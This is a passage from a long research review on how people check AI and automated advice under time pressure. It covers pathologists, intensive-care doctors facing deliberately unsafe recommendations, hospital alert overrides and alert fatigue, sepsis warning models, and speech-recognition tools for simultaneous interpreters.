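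Part of the 7% may also be ordinary inconsistency. People's estimates of tumour cells vary, so some experts would have given an estimate on the other side of 25% the second time even without advice. No group of experts repeated the task without AI for comparison.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, published in March 2026, the same team used the experiment to measure how much the AI's figure influenced the expert's final estimate. Without the countdown, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.41 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.57. With the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.50. On a separate score of reliance from 0 to 1, the countdown added about 0.06, while each step up through four bands of experience subtracted about the same amount. An expert with over 15 years' experience might therefore rely on the AI less with the countdown than a beginner does without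 the countdown.

The experts don't seem to have noticed that they relied more on the AI under the countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that their average confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. If people feel just as confident when they rely more on the AI, they are unlikely to ask for more time.

As with the puzzles, the countdown hurt average performance less when people had AI. Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2, so hurried experts with AI were more accurate on average than unhurried experts without it. That may be a good reason to use AI in jobs where small errors do little harm, but it is a weaker reason where a single large error could lead to the wrong cancer treatment.

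### When hurry makes people ignore the advice

Other experiments found that people under time pressure used advice less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people gave an initial answer, saw the AI's suggestion, then made a final decision. The researchers varied the time for each step separately. Giving people less time to study the problem at the start had no consistent effect on how much they followed the AI, but they usually followed it less when they had less time for the final decision.

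The order of events may explain why this looks like the opposite of what Swaroop and colleagues found. In the alien puzzles where timers did the most damage, people saw the advice before they had an answer. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, people already had an answer when the advice arrived, and changing it took time. In both cases, people in a hurry tended to stick with whichever answer came first. In the model, the marker starts near the AI's answer if the person has seen only that, and near the person's own answer if they have already committed to one.

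Swaroop and colleagues also tested people who answered before seeing the advice. These people followed 36% of bad recommendations without timers and 44% with them. The increase was smaller than among people who saw the advice first, and it could be due to chance. The timers ran during both steps, so these people also had less time to work out a good first answer, which may have made them more willing to give it up.

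People who stick to their first answer also aren't checking the AI's advice, since they reject right advice along with wrong. Whether this does harm depends on how good their first answers were, which researchers can't determine by measuring only how often people follow the AI.

Older research conflicts in the same way. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2008 experiment by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. It also cites two studies of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. A time limit strengthened anchoring in a study by Rastogi and colleagues of people predicting students' performance with AI, but made no significant difference in a study of how shoppers judge prices.

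Reading the advice also takes time, which may explain some of the cases where people ignore it. In Strickland's radar screen task, wrong advice slowed people by about half a second even when they resisted it. That delay matters little when people have ten seconds to decide, but when they have only two, a person who knows the task may do better not to look at the advice.

Designers of systems for emergency dispatchers or traders need to know what the user will have seen before the AI's suggestion arrives. A dispatcher who has listened to a caller for a minute already has a view, and time pressure may make them stick to it. A reviewer who sees the AI's suggestion as soon as they open a new case has no earlier view, so they may rely on the suggestion instead.

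### Minutes instead of seconds

If lack of time were the main reason people miss an AI's errors, people with several minutes for each case should catch nearly all of them. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor saw six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each case, the doctor examined a mannequin, read the charts, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. After the doctor had chosen, a screen showed doses presented as an AI's recommendations. The researchers had made these up, and four of the six were safe, while two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

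The doctors had no time limit. The researchers planned for about seven minutes a case, and *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 5.4 minutes for the 19 doctors whose eye movements could be recorded.

The researchers asked doctors whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, a d′ of about 1.5, so they were clearly vetting the advice. But they would still have let through 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

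Festor and colleagues also give a higher catch rate, 92%, which counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion as well as those who stopped the doses. Their abstract compares this with the 29% false-alarm rate, but the comparison isn't fair, because doctors also asked for a second opinion after 36% of safe recommendations. Those requests should count as false alarms if requests after unsafe recommendations count as catches. The d′ would then be between 1.0 and 1.8, depending on how often the same doctor both stopped the safe doses and asked for help.

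Eye-tracking suggests that the doctors, who had minutes rather than seconds, did most of their checking before the AI's suggestion appeared. They looked at the AI's screen about 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't go back to the patient's chart or the monitor any more than after safe advice. They also didn't clearly pay more attention to the AI's explanations, though Nagendran and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to rule out a difference there. The doctors had already chosen a dose, so they could probably see at once that the AI's was far from it. A reviewer with only a few seconds may be able to make the same comparison, but only if they have already formed a view.

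A second opinion didn't always help. In one unsafe case for each doctor, a researcher playing the nurse argued for the AI's doses, and two junior doctors then let an unsafe recommendation go ahead that they had been about to stop.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors worked through six fictitious written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT or ignore it. One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got suggestions into which the researchers had put serious mistakes. Despite their training and their freedom to ignore the AI, the doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group.

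According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the overall gap of 11.6 points. But no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Doctors working alone might have scored between the two groups or outside that range. The trial therefore shows that errors in the advice reached the doctors' answers, but not how many of those answers the doctors would have got right alone.

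Comparing catch rates across experiments gives no sign that more time means better checking.

| Experiment | Time for each decision | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, Strickland and colleagues | About 2 seconds | 73% | 6% | 2.2 |
| X-rays, first experiment, van Maanen and colleagues | No fixed limit, with prompts to hurry | 74% | 18% | 1.6 |
| Intensive care, Festor and colleagues | About 5 to 7 minutes | 83% | 29% | 1.5 |

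These studies do not show that time makes no difference, because their tasks and the AI's errors also differed. The aircraft task had a definite answer that a student could learn to see in an afternoon. Even specialists are uncertain about the right dose in sepsis, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely, so some of their "false" rejections were reasonable disagreements. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, whereas the pathologists' AI made the mistakes that a real system makes. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to give the same doctors ten seconds for some of these cases and several minutes for others.

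People can sometimes check AI advice within seconds. Strickland's participants distinguished right advice from wrong quite well in about two seconds. More time doesn't guarantee a good check, since trained doctors with no time limit still let dangerous doses through. Experiments that varied the time available suggest that time pressure makes checking worse when the AI's answer comes first, but the effect ranged from 18 percentage points among puzzle-solvers to nothing detectable among pathologists.

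## Clinical alerts: warnings dismissed within seconds

Hospital software has interrupted doctors with warnings for more than twenty years, and it logs how they respond. Unlike most people in the experiments on AI advice, a doctor has already decided to order the drug when the warning appears. Hurried people in the experiment by Cao and colleagues tended to keep the answer they already had, and doctors do the same with most warnings. In many hospitals, most warnings are wrong or irrelevant, so dismissing them is not clear evidence that doctors fail to check.

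### What appears on the screen

Suppose a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. The software checks the order against a database of rules, finds a match and opens a warning box over the screen. The doctor can remove the order, change it, or *override* the alert by dismissing it and going ahead. Some systems require a reason for an override, typed or picked from a menu, and others need only a click. Most of these alerts are *soft warnings*, which the user can dismiss. Some hospitals also use passive alerts, which appear as a line of text beside the order and need no reply.

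Other alerts appear when a doctor opens a patient's chart, before the doctor has entered an order. They usually recommend something the doctor may have overlooked, such as treatment for high blood pressure, and may include a button to postpone the recommendation until the next visit.

The amoxicillin alert is rule-based, so it fires whenever a patient's record meets a written condition, whether or not the alert matters for that patient. A machine-learned alert, like the one for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen, fires when a score derived from past patients' data passes a threshold. A doctor can usually check a rule against the chart in a moment, but it may be hard to tell why a score passed the threshold. Nearly all the research on how long doctors look at alerts, and on whether they are right to override them, covers rule-based alerts. There is less evidence on machine-learned alerts, and most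 of it concerns sepsis.

### How long doctors look

Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, measured the *dwell time* of 1.2 million rule-based pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. Dwell time is the time between an alert appearing and the person closing it. Doctors and other prescribers closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. They closed about a quarter of inpatient alerts in under two seconds, which Elias and colleagues attributed largely to habit.

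Many of these alerts hardly needed more than a few seconds of attention. Only about 4% concerned patient safety, while the rest dealt with missing data, billing paperwork and forgotten tasks. It takes about two seconds to read one common reminder, which noted that the patient's eyes were dilated and suggested offering sunglasses.

Prescribers spent longer on safety alerts (a median of 5.2 seconds) and on alerts that needed more than one click (6.7 seconds). Even 5.2 seconds is too short to read some of the messages in full. A common warning about ordering the wrong kind of blood product is 30 words long, which takes more than seven seconds to read at an ordinary speed of four words a second. Prescribers closed a quarter of inpatient safety alerts within 2.3 seconds. Someone new to the blood warning could not have read it that quickly, though someone who had seen it before might have recognised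 it from the first few words.

Prescribers may not have spent all the extra seconds thinking. Safety alerts more often required them to type a reply or change an order, which also takes time.

During the study, Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure that asked for an explanation or a plan. Its median dwell time was 10 seconds for the first two months, then fell to 6 in the third and stayed there. Doctors may have stopped reading it properly, or they may have learned where the answer boxes were. Elias and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they couldn't link dwell time to what doctors then did for the patient. They also excluded alerts about drug interactions and duplicate drugs because the software couldn't time them.

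The median prescriber saw 12 alerts a month and spent less than a minute a month on them in total. But the 5% of prescribers who saw the most alerts received 41% of the total, an average of 169 each per month. If repetition dulls attention, it probably does so mainly in this small group, and a hospital-wide average would hide the effect.

### How many overrides were right

Researchers check whether doctors override the right alerts by asking pharmacists or doctors to read patients' charts afterwards and judge each override. Nanji and colleagues did this for rule-based medication alerts in outpatient clinics, where prescribers overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts (53%). The reviewers examined 600 of those overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate.

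Nanji's group later studied hospital inpatients and found that prescribers overrode 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) notes that the study covered nearly 340,000 overrides but came from a single institution with an older, home-grown system. Reviewers judged 98% of the overrides of duplicate-drug alerts appropriate, but only 2% of the overrides of alerts recommending a different drug because of the patient's kidneys.

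In six intensive-care units at a Boston hospital, prescribers overrode 88.5% of rule-based alerts, and two pharmacists judged 82% of 2,448 sampled overrides appropriate. The doctor often knew something the software did not take into account. For example, when a doctor replaced one blood thinner with another, the software treated the first as still active and warned against combining them.

Definite or possible harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides in these units, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Nearly all of these cases were only possible harm, meaning the patient's illness could also have caused it.

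The override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors were right to dismiss an alert. AHRQ PSNet (2019) describes a study by Slight and colleagues of more than 150,000 drug-allergy warnings, in which reviewers thought nearly all the overrides were right. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors overrode alerts about drugs and doses unsuitable for patients with weak kidneys about as often, but reviewers thought most of those overrides were wrong.

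| Rule-based alerts | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, Nanji and colleagues | 53% | 53% |
| Inpatients, Nanji and colleagues | 73% | About 60% |
| Intensive care, Boston | 88.5% | 82% |
| Drug allergies, Slight and colleagues | 81% of inpatient alerts, 77% of outpatient alerts | Over 96% |
| Kidney problems, Cho and colleagues | 78% | 29% |

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Most such studies rely on computer logs, but for *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers in person on three English cardiology wards. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

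Doctors may have dismissed an alert without considering it even when reviewers judged the override appropriate. Reviewers in most of these studies looked only at overrides, so they could not determine what share of useful alerts doctors followed.

### When nearly all the alerts are useless

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, looked at both heeded and overridden alerts. Reviewers assessed 382 rule-based, passive alerts from the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital and judged only 28 (7.3%) useful for the patient.

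| | Useful alerts | Useless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor heeded the alert | 13 | 8 |
| Doctor overrode the alert | 15 | 340 |
| Reviewers could not judge the response | 0 | 6 |

The doctors overrode 93% of the alerts, but they did not do so indiscriminately. An alert is a suggestion to change an order, so overriding a useless one counts as catching an error, and overriding a useful one counts as a false rejection. Leaving out the six unclear cases, the doctors caught 340 of 348 useless alerts (98%) and falsely rejected 15 of 28 useful ones (54%), which gives a d′ of about 1.9. If they had overridden 93% of alerts at random, they would have heeded about two of the useful ones instead of 13.

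The doctors made barely more right decisions, though, than they would have by ignoring every alert. They were right in 353 of the 376 clear cases, and ignoring every alert would have made them right in 348. They gained 13 right decisions by heeding useful alerts and lost 8 by heeding useless ones. Whether the net gain of five was worth the trouble depends on what the 13 useful alerts prevented.

The time it takes to read alerts also matters. Suppose reading one properly takes 12 seconds longer than dismissing it by reflex. With 28 useful alerts in 382, a doctor would spend nearly three extra minutes reading for each useful alert found. If only one alert in 100 were useful, it would take 20 minutes. Three minutes is well worth spending to prevent a serious overdose, but 20 minutes is hard to justify for a minor dose adjustment when patients are waiting. A doctor who skims in those conditions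 may be making a sensible choice, even though skimming will sometimes lead to mistakes.

The d′ of 1.9 is probably too high. Park and colleagues counted an alert as useful partly if it had actually helped the doctor, so alerts that doctors heeded were more likely to qualify. The reviewers also agreed only moderately about which alerts were useful, and less about whether the doctor had responded well. The researchers deliberately chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the 7.3% may not hold for the whole system.

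Park and colleagues also found that logs can overstate how often doctors heed alerts. The log recorded doctors as heeding 182 of the 382 alerts, but the reviewers counted at least 155 of those 182 responses as overrides, typically because the doctor had prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours.

### Fatigue or practice

Doctors and researchers call it *alert fatigue* when people get so many excessive or irrelevant alerts that they start dismissing the useful ones too. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites an estimate of about 100 alerts a day for each critical-care patient. In the study by Cho and colleagues, prescribers who saw more alerts overrode more of them, but they may also have had sicker patients or more irrelevant alerts.

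An experiment can separate the number of alerts from these other differences. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues asked 127 university students to complete 60 prescribing tasks as fast as they could. The students used the training version of a real hospital system with rule-based alerts. Alerts interrupted 10%, 50% or 80% of a student's orders, and either a low or a high share of those alerts pointed to a real error. Each student then prescribed 20 more drugs, with the same ten alerts for everyone.

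On those ten alerts, students who had seen few alerts before spent a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.8 for the middle group and 10.2 for those who had seen the most. The relevance of the earlier alerts made no difference. Baysari and colleagues suggest that students learned that reading the alerts was not worth the time. Nobody told the students whether their responses were right, so they could not find out how reliable the alerts were. Hospital doctors seldom get such feedback either.

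But the students who read for less time didn't make more mistakes. The three groups responded correctly to 87%, 91% and 86% of the alerts, and differences that small could be due to chance. By the time the last ten alerts appeared, a student in the low-frequency group had seen about six, while one in the high-frequency group had seen about 48. Students in the high-frequency group may have known where to look by then, so practice explains the shorter times at least as well as fatigue does.

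Worryingly, students in all groups did better when the right response was to override the alert than when it was to cancel the order, with odds of a correct response 4.5 times as high. Overriding let them finish their assigned list, and doctors also have lists to finish.

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues looked in 2026 for an agreed measure of alert fatigue. Only one of the 22 systematic reviews they examined gave a working definition, and it used the number of alerts to stand in for fatigue. Many studies treat the override rate as a sign of fatigue, but Ray and colleagues point out that tired people should override all kinds of alert at similar rates. If the rates differ greatly, the cause may be something else, such as a poorly designed alert or a doctor who underestimates a particular risk.

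In the Boston intensive-care units, prescribers overrode 97% of kidney alerts, many of which concerned trivial matters, but only 2% of alerts about drugs that older patients should not take. This difference might come from a separate habit for each type of alert, since a doctor can learn to dismiss one familiar box on sight and still read the others. General exhaustion with alerts wouldn't produce such different override rates.

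Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has tested this measure yet, and it would be expensive because reviewers would have to judge responses for months. But it targets the right thing, the quality of the responses. By this standard, the fall from 10 seconds to 6 at Duke is not evidence of fatigue, because nobody measured whether the doctors' responses got worse.

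In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Some also reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them, so people can evidently ignore alerts without feeling tired of them.

### Obeying a wrong alert

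Students in the simulated prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues tended instead to obey false alerts. When an alert wrongly warned against a safe drug, they left the drug out in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% when the system had no alerts.

| | False or useless alerts overridden | Correct or useful alerts overridden | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctors, Park and colleagues | 98% | 54% | 1.9 |
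| Medical students, Lyell and colleagues | 36% | 8% | 1.0 |

The two groups saw different alerts, so the gap in d′ does not show that the doctors were more skilled. Their opposite leanings probably came from what they had been told or had experienced. Lyell and colleagues had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and few of the students had any training with such systems. The doctors in Seoul worked with a system whose alerts were usually irrelevant. If a hospital brings in a more accurate alert system, its staff may therefore make fewer needless overrides but obey more of the false alerts that remain.

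The students had enough time and could open a standard drug reference at any point. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a further analysis of the same experiment, reports a median time of 2 minutes 45 seconds for the simpler scenarios and 5 minutes 25 seconds for the complex ones. Among those who used the reference, students without alerts spent 34% of their time reading it, compared with 18% for students with correct alerts and 27% for students with incorrect ones.

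People who looked up the drug named in a false alert were less likely to follow the alert, but 46% of them still did, even though the page they opened contradicted it. Some may have looked at the page without taking it in, which researchers have also observed in aviation. Others may have thought that leaving out a drug was the safer mistake, although the patients needed these drugs.

### Orders already ticked

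An alert can also fill in the order it recommends, so that accepting is the easiest response. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines how doctors used such an alert in a randomised trial at 15 primary-care clinics in 2021 and 2022. The rule-based alert fired when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. It came with a drug order and a blood test already ticked, and also offered a consultation with a kidney specialist.

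The doctor had to accept the alert, defer it to the next visit, or override it and give a reason. Accepting it only moved the order into a basket, where the doctor still had to sign it.

Doctors overrode 60% of the 1,243 alerts and deferred another 15%. They put the blood test in the basket after 28% of alerts but signed only a third of those orders, so about one alert in eleven led directly to a test. They signed 33% to 39% of the basket orders to start one of the two main kinds of drug but only 12% to 14% of those to change the dose, and they signed no orders for the specialist.

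Some of the reasons doctors typed show that they had checked the recommendation. One noted that the patient had reacted to that class of drug with angioedema, a dangerous swelling, and another that the patient did not have kidney disease. Others objected to the interruption, including one who wrote "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is an alert in this software). The most common reasons came from a menu, such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". The paper presents these menu choices as a sign that doctors had read and understood the recommendation, but a doctor in a hurry could also have picked one without reading it.

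The alert still changed what doctors did. Patients whose doctors saw it were more likely to receive treatment in line with its advice (49.9%, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors did not see it), and their blood pressure fell more. Many doctors seem to have dismissed the alert and then placed a similar order themselves later. Counting only the clicks inside the alert would have missed these orders.

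Pre-ticked orders also seem to have led doctors to sign prescriptions unintentionally in four cases. One patient noticed losartan, a blood-pressure drug they had never taken, on their visit summary and wrote to ask about it. Patients reported these cases, so there may have been others that went unnoticed. Doctors had to sign separately, which probably kept the number low.

### Machine-learned sepsis warnings

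A machine-learned alert can weigh many signs at once, but when few patients have the illness, most of its alerts can still be false. Researchers tested a widely used commercial sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and 17% of those without, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. If 70 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, such a model flags about 23 of them, along with 158 of the other 930. About one alert in eight is then correct, close to the 12% the researchers measured.

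Newer models can also produce mostly false alerts. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* reports that at best about 21 in 100 alerts would be true for a model designed for patients with long stays in intensive care. The model predicts sepsis before the illness is obvious, so doctors may also find it hard to tell at the bedside which alerts are true. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, many junior doctors called their hospital's existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

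The most encouraging field results come from TREWS, a machine-learned system that prompts clinicians to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss it. In a study at five hospitals, mortality among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* treats this as rare evidence that an AI alert can improve patients' outcomes. But clinicians weren't randomly assigned to respond quickly. They may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat, and who might have done better anyway.

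Clinicians responded to TREWS more often than to earlier systems, and AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* attributes this to trust. More responses are good if most of the alerts are true, but they don't show that clinicians can pick out the false ones, and Lyell's students trusted their alerts too. A three-hour deadline also gives a nurse or doctor time to examine the patient and order a test, which a three-second deadline does not.

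The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports a randomised trial in Thailand in which hospital staff gave antibiotics within an hour to 68% of sepsis patients in the group with machine-learned alerts and about 60% in the group without. Because the trial was randomised, the result doesn't depend on which patients happened to get a quick response, so the alerts probably did speed up treatment. But the comparison covers only patients who had sepsis, and checking alerts also has to protect patients who don't. Only three of the 11 studies in the review measured what happened to patients or their care.

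Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) gives an example of that protection. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. Treatment for sepsis often begins with a large volume of fluid, which can be dangerous for someone on dialysis. The staff with her knew she was on dialysis and stepped in before the fluid could do harm. Like Ackerson's stories from intensive care, though, this one case can't show how often staff manage to do so.

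Even where staff respond well, a hospital may have too few of them to follow up every alert. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) studied this with records from 85,160 patient stays at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, which still used rule-based sepsis alerts and were considering a machine-learned score. It found that a model with better overall accuracy can produce worse results in practice. The usual accuracy measure averages over every possible alert threshold, but a hospital has to pick one. If its nurses can examine only 20 patients a day, the model's usefulness depends on how many of the 20 highest-scoring patients are really ill.

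## Live interpreting and captioning: checking while the speech goes on

An interpreter who doubts a number on the screen can check it only against their memory of what the speaker said a few seconds earlier, whereas a doctor who doubts an alert can look at the chart again. New speech also keeps arriving while the interpreter checks. People who correct live captions are in much the same position.

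### The time available for one number

A simultaneous interpreter listens to a speech in one language and says it in another while the speaker continues. The interpreter has to stay slightly behind to hear enough of each phrase to translate it. Researchers call this lag the *ear–voice span*. *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools* (Fantinuoli and Montecchio, 2022) reports that earlier research put the average at two to three seconds. *Interpreters in the loop* (Du and Muñoz Martín) cites a study of 16 professionals who averaged 4.1 seconds.

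Numbers are especially hard to interpret. A listener can often guess a missed word from the rest of the sentence, but nothing in a sentence about unemployment indicates whether the figure was 11.274 million or 11.724 million. *Enhancing numerical accuracy in simultaneous interpreting students* (Russello and Carbutto, 2023) cites studies in which error rates for numbers ranged from 21% to 70%. Interpreters usually work in pairs, and the one resting can write down numbers for the other.

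Software such as InterpretBank and SmarTerp can now do this too. It recognises the speech and displays numbers, names and technical terms on the interpreter's screen, alone or highlighted in a running transcript.

Suppose the speaker says "11.274 million" and the figure appears on the interpreter's screen two seconds later. Meanwhile, the interpreter has been finishing the previous phrase aloud and has heard about four more words. The interpreter now has to find the figure, read it, check it against the remembered sound and say it in the other language. The interpreter can skip the check without the audience noticing.

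An interpreter's time to check and act on a suggestion is roughly their usual lag behind the speaker minus the software's delay. Tan, Orăsan and Braun (2025), in *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting*, cite a delay of two seconds for SmarTerp. Russello and Carbutto measured a median delay of 2.7 seconds for InterpretBank. The mean was 4.2 seconds because a few numbers took much longer.

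| Delay before the number appears | Time left for an interpreter 2.5 seconds behind | Time left for an interpreter 4.1 seconds behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds (SmarTerp) | 0.5 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 2.7 seconds (InterpretBank, median) | None | 1.4 seconds |
| 4.2 seconds (InterpretBank, mean) | None | None |

An interpreter with no time left can say the number from memory, leave it out or wait for the screen. An interpreter who waits falls further behind and must remember everything the speaker says in the meantime.

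Fantinuoli and Montecchio tested how long interpreters can wait for a number to appear on a screen. Eight students interpreted a seven-minute English speech containing 25 numbers into Italian. The researchers replaced each spoken number with a beep and showed the number on a screen after a delay. The delay was one second in the first part of the speech and grew by a second with each part, up to five.

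With delays of up to three seconds, the students scored 97% to 99% for accuracy on the numbers. With longer delays they scored 93% to 95%, and other parts of their work suffered more. They stumbled over about 26% of the numbers at four seconds, compared with less than 6% at shorter delays. Their accuracy on what each number referred to was 100% at three seconds and 86% at five. Fantinuoli and Montecchio conclude that interpreters can cope with a three-second delay without major disruption.

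Each of these figures is based on at most 40 numbers, and because the delays always came in the same order, practice or tiredness could have affected the results. The students also could not check the numbers on the screen, because they had heard a beep in place of each one. The experiment therefore measured how long they could wait and still relay a number smoothly. An interpreter who also compares the number with what they heard may need it sooner.

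### Relying on a display that is usually right

Defrancq and Fantinuoli, in *Automatic speech recognition in the booth*, tested InterpretBank on interpreters who had never used such a tool. It showed a running transcript with the numbers highlighted, and about one in 25 of the numbers it displayed was wrong (96% precision). The interpreters did better on almost all types of number with the tool, although they consulted it for only just over half of the numbers.

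The six participants were students, as Peng, Wang and Chen note in *Multimodal input in computer-assisted simultaneous interpreting*. The students did better with the tool available, whether or not they looked at it for a particular number. Defrancq and Fantinuoli see some evidence of a psychological benefit, perhaps because people interpret better when they know help is available.

Peng and colleagues also found signs of overreliance. The students rendered 94.9% of numbers completely when the tool was working, 69.1% in a booth without it, and only 50% when it temporarily stopped working. Skitka's students in the flight simulator likewise missed more events when their aid was silent than students who had no aid.

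An interpreter who expects a number to appear on screen may listen to it less carefully or not write it down. If the screen stays blank, the interpreter can't tell at first whether the software is slow or has missed the number. One number in Russello and Carbutto's experiment took almost 19 seconds to appear. Long before that, the interpreter has to say something and the memory of the sound fades.

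Even so, the tool helped the students more than it harmed them. If these three rates held generally, the software would have to miss about 57% of numbers before interpreters did worse with it than without it, and people would presumably stop relying on it well before then. But the evidence comes from six students, and Du and Muñoz Martín report that only two of them benefited significantly. The numbers spoken while the tool was down may also have been harder than the rest.

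In *Automatic subtitles increase accuracy and decrease cognitive load in simultaneous interpreting*, Li and Chmiel (2024) had 23 professional interpreters work from a video without subtitles and with subtitles that were 100%, 95%, 90% or 80% accurate. Subtitles made the interpreting more accurate, and the results suggested that subtitles work best when they are at least 90% accurate. At every accuracy level, the interpreters looked at the subtitles more than at the speaker. This doesn't prove that they believed the subtitles, since people can read and listen at once, and a speaker's face is little help in checking a number.

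Peng and colleagues asked 30 students interpreting from English into Chinese how they divided their attention. A transcript raised the students' average score from 13.5 to 16.8 out of 24, and adding a video of the speaker raised it to 17.5. With the transcript and video on the screen, 27 of the 29 students whose results counted said they concentrated mainly on the text and used the sound mostly to keep their place in it. Ten had trouble following the text and the sound together, because they missed the sound when they read and lost their place in the text when they listened.

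The students treated the transcript as the source and the speaker's voice as a backup. This did no harm because the researchers had given them a perfect transcript. Peng and colleagues think its accuracy probably made the students less watchful. With real software, an interpreter who listens only to keep their place in the text is unlikely to notice when the text is wrong.

The language on the screen may also matter. In Su and Li's *Eye-tracking visual attention of professional interpreters during technology-assisted simultaneous interpreting*, professionals had both captions in the speaker's language and machine-translated subtitles. They generally looked more at the captions, according to *Machine and Computer-assisted Interpreting*, Lu and Fantinuoli's introduction to a 2025 special issue of *Linguistica Antverpiensia*. Captions are probably easier to check because an interpreter can match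 them to the speech word by word. To check a translated subtitle, the interpreter first has to work out their own translation, and by then may no longer need the subtitle.

### When the display is wrong

Russello and Carbutto compared software with a human boothmate, the older kind of help. Sixteen students interpreted a nine-minute speech about the labour market from English into Italian. The speech contained 64 numbers, many of them difficult. Eight students used InterpretBank, and the other eight each had a fellow student beside them who wrote the numbers down.

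The students with boothmates got 55.6% of the numbers wrong, and those with software got 50% wrong. But the paper's breakdown by type of error shows almost no gap, with 249 errors with a boothmate and 257 with software, about half of the 512 numbers in each group. The two kinds of help were therefore probably about equally useful. It is unclear how much either one helped, because no group worked without help and the researchers didn't keep the boothmates' notes.

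The software displayed 56 of the 64 numbers and got 51 of them completely right. Students in both groups mostly erred by leaving numbers out. Those using the software did so when a number was missing from the screen or appeared too late, which Russello and Carbutto take as another sign of overreliance.

The software garbled some numbers, displaying "1.931 million" as "1.9 130 1 million" and "11.274 million" as "11.2 174 million". Some students recovered by saying "almost two million" and "11 million". They may have combined what they heard with what they saw, or read out only the part of the display that made sense. Another student said "174 million", which matches the end of the garbled figure and is more than 15 times the correct one. Students with software got the order of magnitude wrong 16 times, almost always when the display was wrong or incomplete. Students with boothmates made 10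 such errors.

A boothmate who misses a number can leave the page blank, which may be why students with boothmates often skipped the most complex numbers. Software may display something even when it has misrecognized the speech. "1.9 130 1 million" is obviously garbled, but if the software displays "65 million" for "16.5 million", only an interpreter who heard the original can catch the mistake. Plausible errors like this will probably make up a larger share of mistakes as speech recognition improves and garbled output becomes rarer.

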